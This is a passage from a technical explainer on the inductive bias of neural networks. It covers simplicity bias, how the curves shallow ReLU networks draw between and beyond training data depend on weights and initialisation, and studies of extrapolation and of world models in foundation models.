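Depth has a separate effect. Stacking linear layers does not change which functions a network can represent, as long as no layer is narrower than the input. Yet deeper linear networks were strongly biased towards the constant function, while a single layer was not. The difference therefore came from how gradient descent moves through a different set of parameters. Filter size also mattered in five-layer convolutional networks, which produced blurrier copies as the filters grew and the constant function when the filters covered the whole image.

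More data removed only some of these differences. After training on 60,000 handwritten digits, which rule out a constant output, a 20-layer convolutional network copied many other kinds of image fairly well. Fully connected networks with one and ten layers still copied only digits and blends of digits. "Networks prefer simple functions" is an incomplete prediction here because the identity and the constant function both have very short descriptions, and which one a network learned depended on its architecture.

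### Simplicity bias in random networks

Simplicity bias can exist before any training, because some functions correspond to many more parameter settings than others. Suppose a single unit outputs "yes" when wx + b is positive and "no" otherwise, for the inputs −1, 0 and 1, with w and b drawn independently from the same bell curve centred at zero. Half the time b is larger in absolute value than w, and all three outputs are then the same. "All yes" and "all no" therefore have probability 1/4 each. The four labellings that switch once, such as no-no-yes, have probability 1/8 each, and the two that switch twice never occur. If all eight labellings were equally likely, each would have probability 1/8.

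Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found a much stronger version of this bias in larger networks in 2018. As Mingard and colleagues summarise the result, the probability P(f) that random parameters produce a function f obeys

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants and K(f) is the function's complexity. The ideal measure of complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes the function, but nobody can calculate that in general. They used the size of the function's table of outputs after compression instead. The formula is an upper limit, so it makes complex functions rare without promising that every simple function is common.

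The limit alone does not show that simplicity bias causes good generalisation, since some other property of networks might be responsible. To test this, Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias. They used functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. In a ten-layer network of tanh units, raising the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8 weakened the bias. They trained both versions to fit 64 of the combinations exactly and tested them on the other 64.

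About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random did no better than chance on the test inputs. The network with small initial weights generalised much better on simple targets than the one with large weights, but both did badly on very complex targets. The researchers also tried discarding every solution above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the error of random selection but hardly affected the strongly biased network with small initial weights.

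The large-weight network was more weakly biased, but its simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and this growth is balanced if each function's probability halves with each bit. The small-weight network came close to that balance. In the large-weight network, probability fell more slowly, so the complex functions, being far more numerous, had most of the total probability.

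The same experiments indicate roughly how much of the bias comes from the optimiser. Mingard and colleagues estimated which functions random parameters would produce, counting only those that fit the training data exactly, and compared them with the functions that gradient descent found. The two sets of functions had similar distributions of complexity. In this setting, then, the optimiser added little bias of its own. Performance also dropped with larger initial weights on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but those problems were too big for the full comparison.

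### Which components make networks simple

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) asked whether all architectures have this bias. They drew random weights for many small networks with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, and treated the outputs as a grey-scale picture. They measured the picture's complexity in three ways: the frequencies of the waves that make it up, the degree of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compresses. The three measures largely agreed.

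| Lowers complexity | Has no effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar units | Width | Tanh, Gaussian and sine units |
| Small weights | Size of bias terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal values together, as attention does |

Some of these effects have a simple mechanism. A ReLU unit satisfies max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for positive c, so multiplying its weights and bias by c stretches the output without moving its corner. ReLU networks stayed simple at every depth and weight size in the study. Increasing a tanh unit's weights and bias by the same factor makes its curve steeper, until it resembles a step. Layer normalisation rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, which cancels the effect of large weights. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which lets signals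 bypass the nonlinear units.

Teney and colleagues built a counterexample, a network whose parameters directly set the strength of each frequency. With random parameters, it produced something like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it practically useless because it favours no level of complexity. Simplicity bias is therefore a property of common designs rather than of neural networks in general. Consistent with this, Mingard and colleagues saw the bias weaken in tanh networks with large weights but barely change in ReLU networks.

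The bias of untrained networks carried over after training. In one task the network had to add several integers, take the remainder after division by M, and determine whether the result fell in the lower half of the range. Smaller values of M make the answer flip more often. ReLU networks solved the version with M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they could fit the training data perfectly and still fail on new inputs. Some networks with other units solved all three versions once the researchers tuned a scaling factor inside the units. Others failed at any setting, so matching the target's complexity helps but is not enough.

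In another test, both a digit and a strip of colour predicted the desired output. Networks with a bias towards low complexity relied on the colour, the simpler clue, while those with an intermediate bias were best at recognising the digit. Untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 were also biased towards low complexity and produced fairly repetitive sequences. Changing the type of unit made the sequences more or less complex.

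Teney and colleagues distinguish this effect from spectral bias, which concerns the order in which a network learns frequencies during training. When they started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture biased towards simplicity, the network did not stay complex. They conclude that the architecture, not the complexity of the starting function, drives both the initial and the final result. This differs from the two-weight model, where part of the initialization always remains after training. Teney and colleagues leave open how the effects of architecture and gradient descent combine.

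### Measuring the amount of bias

To put a number on inductive bias, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, ask how lucky a random guess would have to be. Choose a distribution over candidate functions, usually ones that already fit the training data. The bias needed to reach an error of at most ε is

I(ε) = −log P(test error ≤ ε),

where P is the probability that a random candidate does that well. If all eight labellings of the three inputs above are equally likely and only "all yes" is correct, the task needs −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. If the candidates come from the random unit instead, it needs only 2 bits, so the choice of unit has supplied one. If the correct labelling switches twice, the random unit never produces it, and the requirement is infinite.

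*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) introduced the underlying idea and distinguished it from expressivity, the range of functions a model can represent. It gave only an upper bound on the amount of bias needed, whereas the 2024 method estimates the amount directly. In a realistic task, good candidates are too rare to find by sampling. Boopathy and colleagues therefore fit a three-parameter curve to the test errors of the candidates they do sample, and use the curve's tail to estimate the probability of a very low error. This estimate depends on the curve being accurate in a range where there may be no samples.

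They report that tasks with higher-dimensional inputs need more inductive bias, and that neural networks supply a lot of it compared with other flexible models. But the measure depends on the chosen candidates and on the test distribution. If the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, a support gap contributes nothing to the score. The score, given in bits, also measures only how much bias a network has, not which functions it favours.

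### Probing for a direction

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for a specific bias in foundation models, which are networks trained on broad data and then adapted to new tasks. They choose a world model, a rule that assigns each input to an underlying state. They then fine-tune the network separately on many small artificial datasets in which the output depends only on the state, and examine its predictions for new inputs. A network with the right bias should give the same answer for inputs in the same state and usually different answers for inputs in different states.

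Their largest demonstration uses planetary orbits. They simulated solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million of these sequences, or 20 billion tokens, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

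Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state and fine-tuned the network on each. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on planets in our solar system, giving it 1% of the true values, and it predicted the rest poorly.

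In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the network on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula, to summarise its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not involve distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true state as input. Symbolic regression will return a formula for almost any set of numbers, so these results are better evidence that no single simple law fits the network's predictions than that the network uses five strange laws.

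Vafa and colleagues also measured the effect of pretraining by comparing pretrained networks with untrained ones. One task was to track a marker moving along a line with five positions. On a score where 1 means identical answers for identical states, training on next-move prediction raised a Transformer's score from 0.27 to 0.48 and an LSTM's from 0.46 to 0.78. For the board game Othello, the same kind of training left the Transformer's score at about 0.70 and made it worse at telling different boards apart (0.84 to 0.62). Further tests suggested that the networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, since predicting the next move doesn't require telling those boards apart.

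Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit result to how the inputs were encoded. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. Neighbouring bins began with unrelated random vectors, so the network had to learn from data that they were close together. After training, the best linear readout of position from these vectors explained only 86% of the variation. Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small prediction errors from building up.

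They then changed how many past positions the network could see. With a window of 100 positions, a linear readout of the network's internal values recovered 99.8% of the variation in the shape of the orbital ellipse and about 90% of the variation in the force. With a window of two, it recovered 99.9% for the force and about 90% for the ellipse. Two positions are enough in principle to predict the next one, because Newton's laws determine it from the current and previous positions over a short time step. The network with the long window still predicted future positions more accurately, so choosing between the two by prediction error on familiar orbits would have selected the one that represented force less precisely.

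These experiments used a simpler setting, with one planet and one time interval. They also tested what a linear readout can recover from inside the network, while Vafa and colleagues tested how a network extends small new datasets. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would perform better in situations far outside its training data.

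## What curve does a network draw across a gap in one-dimensional data?

For a network with one input and one hidden layer, we can write the inductive bias as a formula and calculate the curve the network draws across a gap. The formula depends on how training limits the weights and on their initial values, so the same data can lead to several different curves.

Suppose the true function is x², and the training data are unlimited and noise-free on the ranges −2 to −1 and 1 to 2. An exact fit follows x² on both ranges. In the gap between −1 and 1, the data determine the curve only at the edges, where its height is 1 and its slope is −2 on the left and 2 on the right. The true value at the centre is 0. The calculations below apply published theorems to this example as illustrations and are not experimental results.

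### Small weights limit the total change of slope

A shallow ReLU network computes

f(x) = c + Σⱼ aⱼ·max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ).

The constants bⱼ are called bias terms, but the name is unrelated to inductive bias. Each unit is flat on one side of the point x = −bⱼ/wⱼ and sloped on the other, so it adds a kink there, changing the slope by |aⱼwⱼ|.

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, asked how small the weights can be if the network has to produce a given function. They measured size by ½Σ(aⱼ² + wⱼ²), which is what weight decay penalises when it ignores the bias terms. Doubling wⱼ and bⱼ while halving aⱼ leaves the function unchanged but changes this cost. For a kink that changes the slope by 4, the weights a = 1 and w = 4 cost 8.5, while a = 2 and w = 2 cost only 4. In general ½(a² + w²) is at least |aw|, with equality when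 the two weights have the same absolute value. The cheapest way to make a kink therefore costs exactly its change of slope, and the whole function costs

∫|f''(x)| dx,

the total change of slope. For a smooth curve this is the integral of the absolute second derivative, and each kink adds the size of its jump.

The full theorem uses the larger of this integral and |f'(−∞) + f'(∞)|, which accounts for any overall tilt. In the example, the tilt is zero if the network continues straight beyond the data, with slopes of −4 and 4. No finite ReLU network can reproduce x² exactly on the arms, but wider networks can approach it while each arm adds no more than 2 to the integral.

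In the gap, the slope has to rise from −2 to 2, so its total variation is at least 4. It is exactly 4 if the slope never decreases, which means the filling is convex. The parabola x² is convex. So is 2|x| − 1, which continues the slope from each edge until the two lines meet in a single kink, and so is the flat line y = 1, which has one kink at each edge. Every convex filling lies between these last two, so the value at 0 can be anything from −1 to 1.

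A filling that leaves that range has a larger total change in slope. If it climbs in a straight line to 2 at the centre and comes back down, its slopes are −2, 1, −1 and 2, so the changes in slope add up to 8. Keeping the weights small therefore rules out the value 2, let alone a million, but leaves −1, 0 and 1 tied. The two fillings of the V in the earlier example also tie, because both change slope by 2.

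Savarese and colleagues saw such a tie when they trained two networks, one with 20 hidden units and one with 100, to fit the same ten points with a very small weight penalty. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but they learned different functions, because a gradual change of slope adds no more to the cost than an abrupt one.

### A rule based on neighbouring points

With a finite sample, we can read off all the tied functions from the data. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, proved a complete description of the exact fits with the smallest weights, for networks that also have an unpenalised straight-line term. The recipe is as follows:

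- Join neighbouring data points with straight segments.
- At each point, note whether the slope increases (positive curvature), decreases (negative curvature) or stays the same.
- If the curvature is positive at two neighbouring points, the network can draw any convex curve between them that fits with the rest of the function. The curve has to stay below the segment that joins the points and above the extensions of the segments on either side. For negative curvature, turn this upside down.
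- If the two curvatures disagree, or either is zero, the network has to draw a straight line.

Suppose the x² data come from points spaced 0.1 apart on each arm. The last segment before the gap runs from (−1.1, 1.21) to (−1, 1), with slope −2.1. Extended to x = 0, it reaches −1.1, so the value there can lie anywhere from −1.1 to 1. With a spacing of 0.01, the range is −1.01 to 1. Sampling the arms more densely moves the lower limit closer to −1, but never above it.

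The rule gives a single answer when the arms bend in opposite directions. If the left arm follows −x² instead, the heights at the edges of the gap are −1 and 1, and the slope at both edges is 2. The average slope across the gap has to be 1, so the slope must fall from 2 to 1 or lower and then return to 2. The total change in slope is smallest when the slope drops to 1 at the left edge and stays there until the right edge, which gives the line y = x.

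Hanin also shows that none of these fits is steeper than the steepest segment between neighbouring data points. If the target's slope never exceeds L and the sample consists of m evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, the error is at most 2L/m everywhere. Up to a constant factor, no method given only L can guarantee a smaller error. This result concerns sampling gaps, which shrink as m grows. At the centre of the x² gap, the nearest example is at least 1 away however many examples there are, and the slopes reach 4, so the same argument limits the error only to 8.

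The theorem describes the fits with the smallest weights, not the path of training. Hanin thinks it plausible that gradient descent with a weight penalty that gradually shrinks to zero ends at one of these fits, but he leaves this open. In an earlier analysis that he cites, adding random noise to the training outputs during stochastic gradient descent led to the same set of functions.

### Penalising the bias terms breaks the tie

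Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, included the bias terms in the penalty. A unit then costs ½(a² + w² + b²), which is at least |a|√(w² + b²). Its kink is at t = −b/w, so this minimum equals |aw|√(1 + t²). The change of slope now has a price that rises with distance from zero, and the cost of a function becomes

∫√(1 + x²)·|f''(x)| dx.

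This formula also assumes that the straight-line term is not penalised. The table compares four convex curves that fill the gap in the x² data. Its last column gives the penalty for very wide networks, which is discussed later.

| Filling | Value at 0 | Total change of slope | Cost with biases penalised | Integral of squared second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kink at 0 | −1 | 4 | 4 | Infinite |
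| All bending between −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 4.16 | 16 |
| Parabola x² | 0 | 4 | 4.59 | 8 |
| Flat, with a kink at each edge | 1 | 4 | 5.66 | Infinite |

The single kink is now the unique best way to fill the gap because the factor √(1 + x²) is smallest at zero. At the centre, this curve has the value −1, one unit below the true value.

The preference for one kink does not require the gap to be centred on zero. The graph of √(1 + x²) is convex, so merging two kinks of the same sign into one at their average position always lowers the penalty. But the preference weakens quickly as the gap moves away from zero. If we move all the data 10 units to the right, the penalty in the gap is 40.1995 for the single kink and 40.2015 for the flat filling. The flat filling's penalty is then only 0.005% higher, compared with 41% when the gap was centred on zero. A difference that small might have little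 effect on what a finite training run finds.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that the best exact fit is unique for any finite dataset. It also has the fewest kinks, provided the data contain no run of six or more consecutive points that all bend the same way. Densely sampled x² data break this condition, and the paper gives a counterexample in which the fit with the smallest weights doesn't have the fewest kinks. The single kink in our gap doesn't depend on this condition because it follows directly from the cost formula.

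Boursier and Flammarion trained networks with 200 hidden units on a small dataset, with and without a penalty on the biases. With the penalty, the learned function had two kinks, the minimum for those data. Without it, the kinks were scattered, one bend became almost smooth and an extra kink appeared at zero. When the initial weights were small, however, both versions produced few kinks. Gradient descent updates biases in the same way as other weights, so Boursier and Flammarion argue that training itself keeps the biases small even if the penalty ignores them. They also note that gradient descent does not always tend towards small weights, since other researchers have found cases where it tends towards fewer kinks instead.

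### Very wide networks draw cubic splines

In very wide networks near the fixed-kernel limit, the kinks stay roughly at their initial positions, and training mainly adjusts how strongly each unit contributes to the output. Gradient descent follows the smallest-norm rule, so among the adjustments that fit the data, it makes the one with the smallest sum of squares.

The sum of squared changes in the output weights is smaller when many units share a change in slope. If one unit with an input weight of 1 supplies the whole slope change of 4, its output weight has to change by 4, which contributes 16 to the sum. If 100 such units with nearby kinks split the slope change equally, each output weight changes by 0.04 and the sum is 0.16. A sum of absolute values would be 4 in both cases, which is why the penalty on total slope change didn't distinguish kinks from smooth bends. As the number of units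 grows, the sum of squares becomes a penalty on the integral of f''(x)², provided the initial kinks are spread suitably.

Williams, Trager and colleagues showed in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019) that the resulting function is a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials whose heights, slopes and second derivatives match where they meet. They checked this by fitting ten points from a square wave, and the network's function approached the spline as they added units. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) also derives a cubic spline in the limit of many units.

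In the x² gap, the second derivative has to average 2, because the slope rises by 4 over a width of 2. For a fixed average, the integral of its square is smallest when it is constant. The spline therefore has f''(x) = 2 throughout the gap, which makes it x² itself, with a value of 0 at the centre.

### The starting weights shape the spline

Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, worked out how the result depends on initialisation. Let f₀ be the network's function before training. With n hidden units, the trained function differs by an amount of order 1/√n from the exact fit that minimises

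∫ (f''(x) − f₀''(x))² / ζ(x) dx.

The function ζ(x) is larger where the initial weights provide more kinks and steeper units, so bending is penalized less there. The theorem applies within the range of the data, after a suitable straight line has been subtracted from the training outputs.

The three cases below use the same data, architecture and optimiser, and differ only in how the input weights and biases are drawn. If both come from the same uniform distribution centred on zero, ζ is constant between −1 and 1, which just covers the gap, and the result is the ordinary spline. If they come from normal distributions with variance 1, the penalty on bending is proportional to (1 + x²)², so it is smallest in the middle of the gap. Ignoring f₀, the second derivative that minimises the total penalty in the gap is then 3.11/(1 + x²)², and the value at the centre falls to −0.22. If the variance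 of the biases is reduced to 0.1, more of the kinks start near zero and the value at the centre falls further, to −0.63.

The term f₀ matters because the penalty in the theorem applies to the second derivative of the change made by training, not of the final function. If the untrained network has a bump inside the gap that vanishes at both edges, removing it would not improve the fit to the training data, so gradient descent leaves it there.

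Stopping training early gives a smoother curve. After t steps, the function approximately minimises the squared error on the data plus the same integral, weighted in proportion to 1/t. The result is a smoothing spline, which bends less than an exact fit but misses the data points slightly. As training continues, this weight falls and the curve moves towards an exact fit.

### When the kinks move

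The kinks in a wide network can move during training. Williams and colleagues show that, in the notation used here, a² − w² − b² stays constant for each unit when gradient descent takes very small steps, so the initial weights determine its value. If it is very negative, the input weight and bias are large compared with the output weight, the kinks barely move, and the network fits a smooth spline. If it is very positive, the kinks move easily and tend to gather at training points where the error is large and opposite in sign to the errors nearby.

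They fitted samples of a sine wave while varying this quantity. At one extreme the learned function was smooth, and at the other, kinks clustered at the sample positions and the function was close to a chain of straight lines.

If every kink in the x² example ended up at a training point, none would remain inside the gap, and the network would cross it in a straight line with the value 1 at the centre. This takes the tendency to its limit and has not been proven for these data. The straight line and the single kink both have a total change of slope of 4, which is the minimum, so a preference for small weights with free biases is compatible with both.

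### The spline is right only for some targets

The spline gave the correct value because x² has a constant second derivative. With dense data on both arms and constant ζ, the heights and slopes at the edges determine the spline in the gap, so we can test it on other targets:

| Target | True value at 0 | One kink | Cubic spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2·abs(x) − 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
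| x⁴ | 0 | −3 | −1 |

The first two targets have the same heights and slopes at the edges, so each method fills the gap identically for both. The spline is right for the parabola and wrong by 1 for the kinked function, and the single-kink filling does the reverse. For x⁴, the edge slopes are −4 and 4, and the spline fills the gap with 2x² − 1, which is wrong by 1 at the centre even though x⁴ is smooth.

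### Other activation functions

Replacing the ReLU changes which kind of bending is penalized. The second derivative of a ReLU is a spike at the kink and zero elsewhere, which is why second derivatives appear in all the formulas above. Jin and Montúfar extend their theorem to other activation functions that a differential operator turns into such a spike, provided scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by a fixed power of that factor.

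Half the square of a ReLU, ½·max(0, z)², has a spike as its third derivative, so with suitable uniform initialisation a wide network of these units minimises the integral of its output's squared third derivative. That integral is zero for quadratic functions, so the network fills the x² gap correctly. It also fills the x⁴ gap correctly, because the minimiser is the polynomial of degree at most five that matches the height, slope and second derivative at both edges, and x⁴ meets all six conditions. Changing the unit moves the prediction for x⁴ at the centre of the gap from −1 to 0, with no new data.

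Tanh doesn't satisfy the scaling condition. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida (2021) study deep networks by starting from infinite width. In their analysis, deep networks with linear units can only join training points with straight lines, while networks with smooth nonlinear units can curve between them. At infinite width, the average prediction is linear in the training outputs, so doubling every output doubles the average prediction in the gap. The cubic spline also has this property.

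### More inputs and more layers

With several inputs, kinks lie along lines or higher-dimensional planes instead of at points, and the formulas become harder to interpret. In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) extend the small-weight result to this case. They take a generalised derivative of the function, whose order grows with the number of inputs, and apply the Radon transform, which records integrals over all such lines or planes.

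For wide networks near their initialisation, Jin and Montúfar show that training adds a linear function plus a weighted sum of the cubed distances to the training points, provided the biases and the directions of the input weights are suitably uniform. With one input, the added function is the cubic spline.

There is little evidence about deeper networks. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with two, three and four hidden layers on their ten points, and each found a function with the minimum cost for a single hidden layer, though they call this example anecdotal. Williams and colleagues warn that their analysis of moving kinks is hard to extend to deeper networks, and that the number of regions it has to track grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They add that the weights of large networks used in practice move well away from their initial values, which limits how far the spline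 results apply.

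## What does a network predict beyond the edge of its data?

Past the last training example, a network's prediction depends on what its units do as the input keeps growing. Known values lie on only one side of this region, whereas a gap between two stretches of data has them on both.

Suppose the true function is again x², but the training data cover only the range from 0 to 2. A shallow ReLU network that fits them has value 4 and slope 4 at x = 2. A kink beyond that point would not improve the fit, and it would add to the total change of slope, which small weights keep down. The network with the smallest weights therefore continues along the line 4 + 4(x − 2). It predicts 12 at x = 4, where the true value is 16, and 36 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The error is (x − 2)², which grows without limit as x increases.

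### Why ReLU networks end in straight lines

With several inputs, a ReLU network of any depth eventually becomes linear along every ray of points tv, where v is a fixed direction and t grows. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) prove this in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, and the slope can differ from ray to ray. Each first-layer unit outputs max(0, t(w·v) + b), which switches on or off at most once along the ray. After the last switch, each of these units is either zero or a straight line in t, so the same argument applies to the next layer. In a tanh network each unit levels off, so the output tends to a constant along each ray.

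This argument does not say how far out the last switch is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, give a rate for networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error in the fixed-kernel limit. For every direction v there is a slope β_v such that

|(f((t + h)v) − f(tv))/h − β_v| < ε for every h > 0,

once t is larger than some constant divided by ε. Getting twice as close to the final slope takes at most about twice the distance.

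The proof uses the smallest-norm rule. In this limit the trained function f is a fixed weighted sum of features, with one group of features for each random vector w. A group contains the input, with a 1 appended for the bias term, if w·(tv, 1) is positive, and zero otherwise. While no group switches, every feature is linear in t, and so is f. Dividing by t doesn't change the sign of w·(tv, 1), and (v, 1/t) approaches (v, 0) as t grows, so a group still has to switch if w·(v, 1/t) and w·(v, 0) have different signs. For v of length 1, the angle between (v, 1/t) and (v, 0) is arctan(1/t). The random vectors point equally in all directions, so the share of groups that still have to switch is proportional to this angle, which is less than 1/t. The features grow in proportion to t, but the share of groups that switch between t and t + h shrinks faster than the features grow.

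In one dimension, if the weights and biases start as standard normal values, about 15% of the kinks lie to the right of x = 2, 3% to the right of 10 and 0.3% to the right of 100. Some of the units with distant kinks are active throughout the data, contribute to the fit and switch off further out, so the slope of 4 in the x² example is only approximate in a very wide network.

In practice, a network's predictions become nearly linear soon after the inputs leave the range of the training data. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to trained networks' predictions outside the data, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation, across different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. The networks extrapolated badly when the target was a quadratic, a sum of cosines or a sum of square roots. With suitable settings, they could extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute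 values, which has kinks but is straight along every ray from the origin.

### When the straight line is correct

A network can extrapolate wrongly even when the target is linear. A ReLU network with one input and no bias terms can bend only at zero, so it always computes a·max(0, x) + c·max(0, −x) for some constants a and c. If the target is 3x and all the examples have positive x, the data fix a = 3 but do not constrain c. If the network starts as the zero function, gradient descent leaves c at zero, and the network predicts 0 at x = −1 instead of −3. A linear model without a bias term would learn the correct function from a single example.

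Xu and colleagues show that a network with d input features, in the fixed-kernel limit, learns a linear target exactly everywhere from 2d examples placed along d perpendicular directions and their opposites. Their more practical condition is that the support of the training distribution contains a connected region that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. The network then converges to the linear target at every point, however distant, as the number of examples grows. In their experiments, errors were small under this condition and much larger when some features took only one sign or stayed constant in the training data.

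The paper connects this condition to spurious correlations. If a photograph collection shows camels only in deserts, it lacks some combinations of features, so the data leave out some directions and the condition fails.

### Networks that already contain the nonlinear step

Graph neural networks seemed to contradict these limits, because researchers had seen them solve nonlinear problems on graphs much larger than those in training. Such a network keeps a set of values for each node and updates them in rounds. In each round, it runs a small ReLU network on the values of each of the node's neighbours and usually adds up the results.

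Xu and colleagues explain the successes with the shortest-path problem. The classic Bellman–Ford algorithm updates a node's distance from the start by

new distance of u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance of v + length of the edge from v to u).

If two neighbours are at distances 3 and 7 and their edges have lengths 5 and 2, the candidate distances are 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 2 = 9, and the new distance is the minimum, 8. Only the minimum is nonlinear. If a graph network takes a minimum over neighbours, its small ReLU network only has to learn the addition, which it can extrapolate to much longer edges. If the graph network sums over neighbours instead, the ReLU network also has to approximate the minimum, and that approximation breaks down outside the training range.

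The experiments supported this. Building in the right operation greatly reduced the error on graphs with new sizes, structures and edge lengths, but made less difference on graphs like those in training. The training graphs also had to be varied. When the task was to find the largest number of neighbours any node has, networks with a built-in maximum extrapolated worse after training on cycles, ladders or graphs in which every node has four neighbours.

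Changing the inputs can also help a network extrapolate. To predict how bodies move under gravity, a network given masses, positions and velocities has to learn a nonlinear force. For each pair of bodies, the researchers added an input equal to the mass of one body times the vector to it from the other, divided by the cube of the distance between them. This input can be calculated from the existing ones, so it adds no new information, but it leaves the network with only linear steps to learn. Predictions for unseen masses and distances improved. The researchers had put the law of gravitation into the inputs, so the network could hardly have discovered it. Their general claim that a network can extrapolate if its learned parts only need to be linear remains a hypothesis, though they prove it for a simplified version of the neighbour-counting task.

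### Unfamiliar images and text pull predictions towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as high-dimensional inputs, such as images, became less like the training data, networks' predictions often moved towards a constant instead of continuing along a straight line. This was roughly the constant that gives the lowest training loss without using the input. For squared error, it is the average training output, and for a classifier, it is the set of class frequencies in the training data. For x² on the range 0 to 2, the best constant under squared error would be about 1.33, whereas the straight line gives 36 at x = 10.

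The experiments covered eight datasets, three loss functions, convolutional networks and a Transformer. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. In nearly all cases, the more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the network's predictions came to the best constant. One loss function trains the network to predict a spread as well as an average, and the predicted spread rose on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not just shrinking towards zero. The evidence from text is weaker because the researchers kept only unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, and a model may well be less confident about those anyway.

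Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers. The weight matrices of a trained network respond strongly to only a few directions, and the internal values for training inputs lie mostly along them. The values for unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal. In the later layers, the bias terms determine most of the output. When they replaced the internal values near the end of the network with zeros, the output came close to the best constant prediction.

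The drift has exceptions. Adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the network, produced larger internal values than ordinary images and predictions further from the constant. When a network estimated ages from faces, its predictions drifted toward the constant for blurred images but away from it for images with speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

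The loss determines the constant, so engineers can partly control the constant by choosing the loss. In one test with ten classes, the network predicted the reward for each possible choice: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The average rewards are −3.5 for naming any given class and 0 for declining, so a network whose predictions drift towards these averages declines more often. The network did so as the images became noisier, while a standard classifier kept naming classes. This test doesn't establish whether a network's confidence is a dependable warning in general.

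### How both findings can hold

The two results concern different ways an input can fall outside the training data. Xu and colleagues keep the input's direction fixed and increase its length. Many of the changes that Kang and colleagues study, such as rotating a digit or blurring a face, alter the pattern but keep the pixel values in their usual range. Their theorem also assumes inputs of length at most 1.

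A ReLU network without bias terms shows how the same network can do both. Multiplying its input by a positive number t multiplies its output by t:

f(tv) = t·f(v).

Suppose a familiar pattern of length 1 gives an output of 5 and an unfamiliar one gives 0.1. The second output is close to zero, as expected when the signal shrinks. But if we make the unfamiliar input a thousand times longer, its output rises linearly to 100. Bias terms replace the zero with a constant and delay this linear growth, but they do not prevent it. Layer normalisation after the first layer can prevent it, because it cancels the effect of longer inputs just as it cancels the effect of large weights.

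Linear extrapolation matters more for networks that process physical measurements, because they are more likely to receive inputs larger than any in training. An image classifier trained on photographs and then given sketches is closer to the conditions in which predictions drift toward a constant.

### Units that repeat

Far enough from the training data, a ReLU network's output becomes a straight line and a tanh network's approaches a constant, so neither can continue a wave. Ziyin and colleagues trained both kinds of network, with 512 hidden units, on samples of sin(x). Both fitted the samples but did not reproduce the repetition beyond them.

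The obvious remedy is a unit that outputs sin(z), but gradient descent has trouble with it. Shifting z by 2π leaves the output unchanged, which creates endless copies of every solution, and the gradient at one point cannot reveal that the function repeats. Ziyin and colleagues instead propose a unit they call Snake,

x + sin²(ax)/a,

whose slope is 1 + sin(2ax). The slope is never negative, so the unit keeps rising, much like a ReLU, while its second term repeats. The rising parts of different units can cancel, which leaves a pure wave. With enough units, a network with one hidden layer can come arbitrarily close to any continuous periodic function along the entire number line. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it does not show that training finds them.

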